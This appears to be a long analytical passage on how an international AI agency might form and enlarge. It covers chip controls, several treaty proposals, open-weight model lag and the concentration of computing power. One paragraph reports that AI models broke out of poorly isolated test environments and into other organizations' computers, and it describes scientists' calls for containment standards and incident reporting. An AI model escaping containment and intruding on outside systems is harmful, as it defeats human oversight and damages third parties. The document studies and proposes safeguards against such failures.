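The UN's work on AI began with universal membership, so its founders did not need to plan for enlargement. In September 2024 the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, and it settled their terms in a resolution of 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess research, while the Dialogue is a regular meeting open to all UN members. Neither can give orders to a government or a company.

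Universal membership addresses the complaint that a few countries decide for everyone, but governments can still form smaller groups and use several forums at once. Russia, for example, promotes its approach to AI through the Global Dialogue, WAICO and BRICS, according to Klerk.

In September 2026, 20 countries and the EU issued a statement on exploring an international body for AI. This is closer to an AI agency than anything Pax Silica or WAICO does, and it is evidence of some demand for one. But the governments have agreed only to explore the idea, not to accept inspections or give up control, and they can still withdraw when the terms become clear.

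### American and Chinese positions

China presents itself as the more open of the two leading powers. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. The State Department has said that Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any one country. Openness is easy for China to offer while WAICO requires so little of its members, and China has not yet had to decide whether to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories.

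In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was still not operational in mid-November. Before November's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would use the talks there to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Until the mechanism works, the two governments rely largely on direct contact between senior officials.

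At the APEC summit President Trump rejected "globalist" regulation of AI. This is consistent with Pax Silica and the talks with China, because neither gives foreign governments a say in what American companies develop, whereas an agency with powers of inspection would. He later appeared open to moderate rules, which suggests that his position could still change, but accepting such rules at home would not commit him to letting an international body enforce them.

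## Which mechanisms would act on an AI agency

Pax Silica and WAICO grew quickly while requiring little of their members. An AI agency with power over developers would require much more, and the pressure on it to enlarge would depend on what it did. An agency that only published safety standards could admit every state at little risk, while one that ran a laboratory for the most advanced models would have to trust each new member with the laboratory's secrets.

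### Five possible functions

If the agency set safety standards and inspected developers, spillovers would give it a reason to cover as many states as possible. Models developed in one country can harm people in others, and strict rules in some countries may drive developers to laxer ones, much as strict banking rules drive away dirty money. The standards themselves cause little crowding, since one more state can follow them without making them less useful to the rest.

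Inspection is harder to open to more countries, because inspectors may learn how a company trains its models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns that states with weaker AI industries may use an agency to learn technical secrets, as scholars believe some states did at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Even allies restrict each other's access. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, and lifted the block only in October 2026.

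Supplier logic would matter most in an agency that controlled chips and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. O'Keefe (2024) writes in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, so a fairly small group could include most of the important suppliers. Weights are harder to control because anyone with a copy can easily make another. The agency would want every state that makes chips or hosts leading developers to join, but it would gain little by giving a vote to states that only buy.

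An agency that shared access to AI models would attract many applicants, since most states would receive something they lack and give up little. The founders' willingness to admit them would depend on what the agency shared. Many countries can use the same finished model, but a chip running it for one country is not available to another, so computing power would run short much sooner as members joined. Competition might make the founders more generous. O'Keefe expects that a US-led scheme may have to compete with Chinese offers of technology with fewer conditions.

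A joint laboratory comes closest to a best-shot good, because one successful laboratory could supply everybody. Adding members would spread its costs, but each member could also leak its work, as in the Five Eyes example. If the founders wanted the laboratory to end a race between countries, they would still have to include any state, even an unfriendly one, that would otherwise run a competing laboratory.

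| Function | Pushes towards enlargement | Keeps the club small | Likely shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Spillovers, legitimacy, little crowding | Strict rules are harder to agree in a large group | Open to nearly all |
| Inspecting developers | Spillovers | Technical secrets, founders' wish for control | Many states under the rules, few in charge |
| Controlling chips and weights | Supplier logic | Each new member may gain a veto | All capable suppliers, few others |
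| Sharing access or benefits | Cost of exclusion, rival offers, legitimacy | Scarce computing power, members that leave with what they received | Many members, with different levels of access |
| Running a joint laboratory | Shared costs, need to include competitors | Technical secrets, founders' go-it-alone power | A few states |

An agency that did all of this would face conflicting pressures, so some proposals separate the functions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation, an international agency that certifies it, an agreement not to sell advanced chips to uncertified states, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies train the most advanced models. Many states could then accept certification while only a few joined the project.

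### Chip access as a reason to join

In all four arrangements, access to advanced chips is a key incentive to take part. Suppose a year's supply of chips from the club is worth 10 to a state, the burden of the club's rules is 4, and the state could get chips worth 3 elsewhere. It joins, because membership leaves it with 6 rather than 3. If another supplier's chips improve and become worth 7, the state stays out unless the founders reduce the burden to less than 3 or offer something more. The incentive is therefore weakest for a state that can make good chips itself, and this may be the state the founders most need.

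How the founders deliver the chips also affects whether a state stays in the agreement. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave and keep the chips and model weights it had received. In the example, a state that got five years of chips at once could leave after one year and avoid the burden of 4 in each remaining year. If the founders rented out computing power one year at a time, leaving would reduce the state's yearly gain from 6 to 3.

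The founders must also be willing to refuse chip sales to states that stay out, because a buyer that expects to get chips anyway has no reason to accept inspections. The United States prepared a rule that would have divided all countries into three groups, as the Carnegie Endowment explained in May 2025. Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, and countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could not have bought the chips. A large group fell in between. Before the rule took effect, the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal it.

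### How the proposals treat outsiders

Trager and colleagues rely mainly on the cost of exclusion. Their International AI Organization would certify governments rather than companies, checking whether each government has adopted the international standards and can enforce them. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips and models to them. Similarly, in aviation, the United States can already bar a country's airlines if that country does not comply with international safety standards.

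Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade limits a condition of certification. Club members usually prefer to let others punish outsiders, but under this rule a state that did not punish them would lose its own certificate. The rule should strengthen a cascade like Baldwin's, because each new member automatically closes its market to states still outside. Trager and colleagues accept that the cascade could also reverse. If a few states with large markets left, the others might drop the requirement.

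The import limits work only if certified states buy a large share of the world's AI products and can tell which AI a product depends on. The first condition would be hard to meet without both the United States and China, and either could rely on its own large market if it stayed out. The second condition is doubtful because a machine part carries no trace of the model that helped design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

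Poor countries might fail certification because they lack trained staff. Trager and colleagues would let such a country ask the organization to monitor its companies directly, while the country remained responsible for penalties. This addresses a weakness of FATF, which can press a poor country to reform but cannot carry out its inspections.

O'Keefe's proposal, Chips for Peace, relies on supplier logic and shared benefits. Members would regulate dangerous frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members, and together deny outsiders the hardware and models they would need to undercut the rules. Most states willing to accept all three commitments could join, and a member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of its chip supply. O'Keefe also wants the likely recipients of benefits to help design the scheme from the start, which could prevent some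 complaints about legitimacy.

Chips for Peace depends on the allies' control of the chip supply. O'Keefe concedes that if China built an independent chip industry, the scheme would be "seriously weakened" unless it admitted China.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of highly advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that would include China from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents the draft, which aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until it is safe to do so. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000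 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues treat superintelligence as a weakest-link problem, in which one state could endanger everyone. They therefore want all states to join the agreement, but give most of them no vote on the main decisions. An Executive Council would make those decisions by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the agency's technical staff. The Council would at first include only the United States and China, but could add members later. The founders could admit every state to the agreement without giving up control, because joining it would not bring a seat on the Council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council kept control in much the same way when it grew in 1965, by keeping their vetoes.

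States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from its members. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the danger. To encourage others to join, the founders could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, then impose economic sanctions. If a state still worked towards superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt its work, which would be closer to coercion than to go-it-alone power.

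The draft's main condition is that the American and Chinese governments fear superintelligence enough to halt their own companies' most advanced work. That condition does not hold. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was that afraid in mid-2025, and the two governments' talks in 2026 about warning each other of incidents are a much smaller step than halting that work.

In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a more modest proposal in an open letter. They called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to register serious security incidents. In the preceding months, models had got out of poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organizations' computers. The scientists want developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks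 at first, and want compulsory reporting of containment failures. They would leave the body's development to consultation with governments and experts, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

This proposal relies on spillovers, and the incidents show that these exist. A register also causes almost no crowding, because each new member adds cases the others can learn from. Toby Walsh, one of the signatories, compares the register to how the aviation industry studies accidents, and says that shared reporting need not mean one regulatory system for all countries. States that disagree about regulation could therefore still join. The register also needs governments and companies to report honestly even when an incident reveals a weakness, which is harder to achieve. Delaying publication, as proposed in the letter, would help.

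Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to human existence. His view partly matches the letter, which describes some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Containment standards exist to prevent engineering failures, so his view is a weak objection to them. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, objected more directly a few days earlier, saying that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI. But an EU law cannot oblige other governments to report incidents to one another.

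| Proposal | Founders | Treatment of outsiders | Condition most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A group of aligned states, or a wider group | Trade limits until certified | Tracing the AI behind a product |
| O'Keefe | United States and democratic allies | No advanced chips or models; most willing states may join | Continued control of the chip supply |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | No AI chips, then sanctions and stronger measures | Both governments' willingness to halt development |
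| Scientists' letter | For governments to settle | Compulsory reporting, with later publication | Honest reporting |

### The United States with its allies, or with China

Whether founders can go ahead alone depends on how far behind the nearest outsider is. Suppose a strict limit on AI development imposes a burden of 2 on each founder because its companies fall behind. Each founder gains 5 in safety if every developer obeys the limit, 4 if the only outsiders are far behind, and 1 if a close competitor stays out.

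| Founders | Gain in safety if others stay out | Burden | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and allies | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| United States and China | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The allies would be better off without the limit, so China would have little reason to believe that they would adopt it alone. The United States and China could gain from the limit even if nobody else joined. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, while the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up with both countries.

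For other functions, such as pooling research or denying chips to competitors, the allies have go-it-alone power because they can gain even if no other state joins. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies, including the rest of the Five Eyes. An allied agency would therefore be better placed to keep its members ahead than to slow development worldwide.

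Leakage would also differ. An allied agency would include most chip suppliers, but they might not adopt the same controls. Despite months of lobbying, the United States introduced its October 2022 chip export controls without its allies' prior agreement. Almost a year later, Germany and South Korea had not adopted controls, according to The Diplomat (2023). China would remain outside the agency, with its own developers and a growing chip industry.

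A club founded by the United States and China would begin without Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are both key to the chip supply chain. By supplier logic, they should be among its first recruits. Scher and colleagues would encourage Taiwan to accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear sites through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. The founders could also cause leakage, since each might run a secret project. The draft therefore lets each founder use its own intelligence services to check on the other, in addition to the agency's inspections.

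China would probably lead a rival to an allied agency, and it already has WAICO as a possible base. If the United States and China ran an agency jointly, a rival would lack both leading AI powers. The EU, India or others might still dispute the right of two governments to decide for everyone, and take the issue to the UN. But a founder's departure would endanger the joint agency more than a rival would, because the remaining founder would then have a close competitor outside the rules.

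| | United States and allies | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Go-it-alone power | Strong for chip controls and joint research, weak for limits on development | Strong for limits on development while both stay in |
| Main leakage | Chinese chips and models, allies with weaker controls | Secret projects by the founders, suppliers outside the agreement |
| Chance of a rival | High, probably led by China | Lower, but excluded states may dispute its legitimacy |

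### Closed blocs and weak rules

Trager and colleagues think that starting with a small group of aligned countries would make it easier to agree quickly and share secrets, but that other states would be less likely to accept the group's authority or follow its standards. The Chinese government opposes exclusive groupings altogether. Starting with a closed group could create lasting blocs if states that were denied chips built their own industry and then had no need to join.

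O'Keefe replies that other states could join the allies later. He leaves open whether these would have to be democracies, and thinks states may one day have to cooperate across ideological divides, as they did during the Cold War. Trager and colleagues add that a small agreement could help a wider negotiation by giving its members an outside option. States that delayed the wider deal would know that the others could go ahead without them.

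*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also defends an allied project, arguing that it could be more legitimate and less adversarial than one led by large technology companies or a particular state. Even if it were, outsiders might not accept it. A promise to admit them would be more credible if the founders wrote the entry conditions into the agreement and let a majority approve applicants. Applicants could then appeal to a written promise, as the eastern European states did, and one member could not block them over a quarrel.

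Another objection to starting with only the United States and China is that two governments would rule over the rest. Scher and colleagues reply that their Council reflects where power over AI lies, and that the agreement is easier to change if few states have to consent. They also recognize that countries with strong economies and militaries will join only if it serves their interests, so the founders may have to offer some of them seats. Trager and colleagues suggest a more flexible rule, borrowed from the IAEA, which reserves board seats for whichever states are currently most advanced in nuclear technology. Under a similar rule for AI, a state that became one of the leaders would get a seat without a new negotiation, though states without frontier AI would need representation too.

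Admitting every country from the start avoids much of this resentment but may produce weak rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments outside the two leading powers address much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. A body that included all of them would first have to agree on which models its rules covered.

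American opposition is a larger obstacle. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* described the call as unlikely to lead to concrete rules, largely because the US government opposed them. The Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or come under the influence of Chinese companies. A universal body that needed American consent would probably begin with little power.

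Trager and colleagues answer that states can combine models. All countries could adopt minimum standards, while aligned states enforced stricter ones among themselves. Scher and colleagues propose building up in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to increase trust. The scientists' register of incidents would suit the first stage, because states can share reports before they agree on limits.

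Governments may nevertheless start with a smaller group. Arab48 reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with his G7 counterparts in September 2026 about a "technology stability council" that would assess models. The G7 includes the United States but not China, so a council limited to G7 members could not inspect Chinese developers without China's consent.

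## How the spread of frontier AI capability would change the pressure to enlarge

An AI agency could cover nearly all frontier training today if the United States and China consented. By Dror Poleg's count to August 2026, the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models. But capability can spread faster than clubs admit members. India's bid for full membership of the International Energy Agency has taken more than two years, while the best freely available AI models trail the leading ones by only a few months.

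### Using, copying and training a model

Other states can get frontier capability by using a model through its provider, copying its weights, or training their own. Each route has a different effect on which states want to join an agency and which states its members want to admit.

When people use a model through a provider, the model stays on computers the provider controls, so the provider can charge for it, watch for misuse, and cut off a customer or a whole country. A state that depends on such a model has a lot to lose if the founders reserve it for members, so wide use makes exclusion more harmful to non-members. Wide use adds less to spillovers, because the provider can act against users who cause harm.

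Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, developers cannot withdraw such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. Open weights therefore reduce what countries lose by being excluded from a club, and they increase spillovers.

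A state outside the club has less reason to join if it can download an open-weight model that is a good substitute for the club's, or buy good chips elsewhere. People in outside states can also use that model to do more harm to the members. In the earlier spillover example, if the harm from each outsider rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the club's best size grows from about 14 states to 20. The members then want more states to join when fewer want to, so they must loosen the rules, pay newcomers or put pressure on outsiders.

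The most valuable states to admit are those whose companies publish the strongest model weights, because a single company's release reaches the whole world. Nearly all of these companies are Chinese, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Admitting a state that only downloads models helps much less, unless its police can find and stop people who misuse them.

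Open weights also leave outsiders dependent on chips and on a few companies continuing to publish. The largest models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, are impractical to run locally. @IT reports that Moonshot set stricter licence terms for Kimi K3 than for its predecessor, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model. An outsider can keep the weights it already has, but they will gradually fall behind newer models.

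A state has neither weakness if it can train a frontier model itself and controls enough chips. It can sell access or publish the weights, which makes it a new supplier. The club then needs that state more than before but has less to offer it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Edwards and Emberson measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to outscore the earlier leading model. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

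AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models on cyberattacks and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not led the field even when new, so the range of four to seven months understates its lag.

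Newer figures do not show a clear trend. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) suggests the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips and American companies are making their models harder to copy.

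Some of these differences come from the tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could be nearly eight. But private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies that may not run them well.

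A lag of half a year behind the frontier matters little to a government that wants AI to process tax returns, but much more to one whose military rival has the newer model. Open weights therefore do least to make up for exclusion when a state competes closely with a member, and such states may be the ones that members most want under the rules.

### Where the computing power is

The ability to train frontier models is spreading much more slowly than the weights. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18 per cent for all other countries. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter relaying the same research, the American share of new computing power rose from 60–63 per cent a year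 in 2022–24 to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

Ownership is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the Chinese share at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips.

Estimates of China's AI computing power are rough. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, and its middle estimate is about a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 by two separate methods, but claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

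A chip's location is also weak evidence of who uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their computing power from data centres abroad. In November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. Whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule is uncertain.

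China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

### Why access widens while the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how a capability can spread without the leaders losing their lead. Chips deliver more calculations per dollar each year, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same result. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, which helps the leaders too (the performance effect).

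Suppose the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls tenfold. A developer with $100 million can then train a model that used to cost $1 billion. But a leader that still spends $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $10 billion, so it stays ahead and discovers new capabilities first. If it also doubles its budget, its lead grows. Leaders have spent much more over time. Pilz and colleagues cite training costs of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

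The leaders lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better. Smaller developers can also get capability without paying for training, by using a provider's model, downloading published weights or stealing private ones.

The pressure on an AI agency to enlarge depends largely on whether a danger begins at a fixed level of capability or exists only at the frontier. If any model above a certain level can help an amateur break into a power grid, the access effect will put such models within reach of more and more states, and the agency will have to cover all of those states. If only the most advanced model is dangerous, the performance effect keeps the danger with the best-funded developers, and a small club can cover it for longer.

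### How quickly a training run gets cheaper

If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log r years. The table starts from a training run that costs $1 billion.

| Cost falls to | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

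Both rates are assumptions. Pilz and colleagues give two examples that are closer to the lower rate. Training an image classifier to a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, a factor of about 3.2 a year. Both examples are old, and neither is a good guide to the most advanced models.

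*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) suggests that the rate may also depend on the size of the training run, which earlier estimates ignored. Some new algorithms save proportionally more on large runs than on small ones, so they help rich developers most. The cost of the final run also excludes experiments, which take up most of AI companies' computing budgets, so a country that can afford a $100 million run may not be able to afford the research needed to make it succeed.

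Open-weight models are closer to the frontier than these rates alone can explain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-weight developers as having about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. That should put them about two years behind at a rate of threefold a year, and more than a year behind at sixfold, but most measurements put them three to seven months behind.

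Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) is probably part of the answer. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it. If a twofold gap remains, the expected lag is about eight months at a rate of progress of threefold a year and five months at sixfold, which is near the measured range. This match does not prove the explanation, because tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, and the gap in spending on a single training run may be smaller than the gap in total spending.

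If the founders of an AI agency let everyone use their models, outsiders become more dependent on them, but competitors can use the models' outputs to train substitutes, a process called distillation. Restricting access delays those substitutes but gives states without access more reason to want them.

### Two capable states

If only the United States and China can train frontier models, and they found an agency together, their go-it-alone power would outweigh the pressure to enlarge, and they would have little need to share control. Most other states would accept the rules to get access to models and chips, but few would get a vote. The two governments could also stop their companies from publishing frontier weights, which would restore much of the disadvantage of being excluded.

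If the United States founded the agency with its allies instead, then by supplier logic China would be the one new member it needed. China would know this and could ask for a lot in return for joining. The founders might prefer to stay small and rely on chip controls.

Signs of this future would be the two countries keeping over 80 per cent of new computing power, models trained elsewhere falling further behind, and Chinese companies no longer publishing their best weights. The first matches the figures since 2022. The last has not happened, although some licences have become stricter.

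### About ten capable states

If eight more states learned to train frontier models, the need to include other suppliers would become the main reason to enlarge the agency. The two founders' refusal to release a dangerous model would work only if none of the eight sold or published one. If each had a 0.2 chance of doing so, the refusal would have only about a 0.17 chance of holding, so the founders would have to bring in nearly all eight.

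The newcomers would also have better alternatives to joining than they have now, because they could sell to one another or build a rival agency. The club would therefore probably enlarge to about ten members, on terms that gave the newcomers real influence, and then slow down, as the Missile Technology Control Regime did. One of the ten could block an eleventh capable state from joining.

The founders would get better terms by admitting these states before they became capable. The cost table suggests that the founders might have only a year or two after their own first $1 billion training run before others could repeat it for $100 million. Many accessions take longer than that, so the founders would benefit from agreeing on entry conditions in advance.

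One sign that this future is arriving would be companies in several other countries training models from scratch that come within about a year of the frontier. Adapting a downloaded Chinese model would not count, because the developer would still depend on the next Chinese release. A falling American share of new computing power would be another sign, but that share has been rising.

### Very many capable actors

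If dozens of states and many private groups could produce dangerous models, spillovers would dominate and supplier logic would matter much less. With fifty independent sellers outside the club, the chance that none of them undercuts a refusal to sell is about 1 in 70,000. Rules that apply only to large training runs would also miss much of the danger. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes how capabilities are moving into models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which increasingly run on cheap hardware.

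If frontier AI capability spread widely, an agency would have reason to admit almost every state, but membership would achieve less. A government can promise not to build a dangerous model itself, yet it may be unable to find a criminal group that runs one on a few computers. The agency would probably have many members with light duties, such as reporting incidents and helping one another's police, and it would put pressure on governments that shelter offenders.

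The founders would still have something to offer, because of the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. AISI likewise describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. An agency that gave its members those months to prepare would put excluded states at a new disadvantage. The head start would help less against biological weapons, where a better model may not help defenders enough to stop an attacker with a weaker one.

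Two states could still dominate frontier training while very many actors had the frontier capabilities of a year or two earlier. The clearest sign of this spread would be small models passing dangerous-capability tests that only frontier models pass today. Another sign would be the leaders' newest models no longer doing better on those tests. Neither has happened for the hardest cyberattacks. Even Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It is also probably too large to run on cheap hardware.
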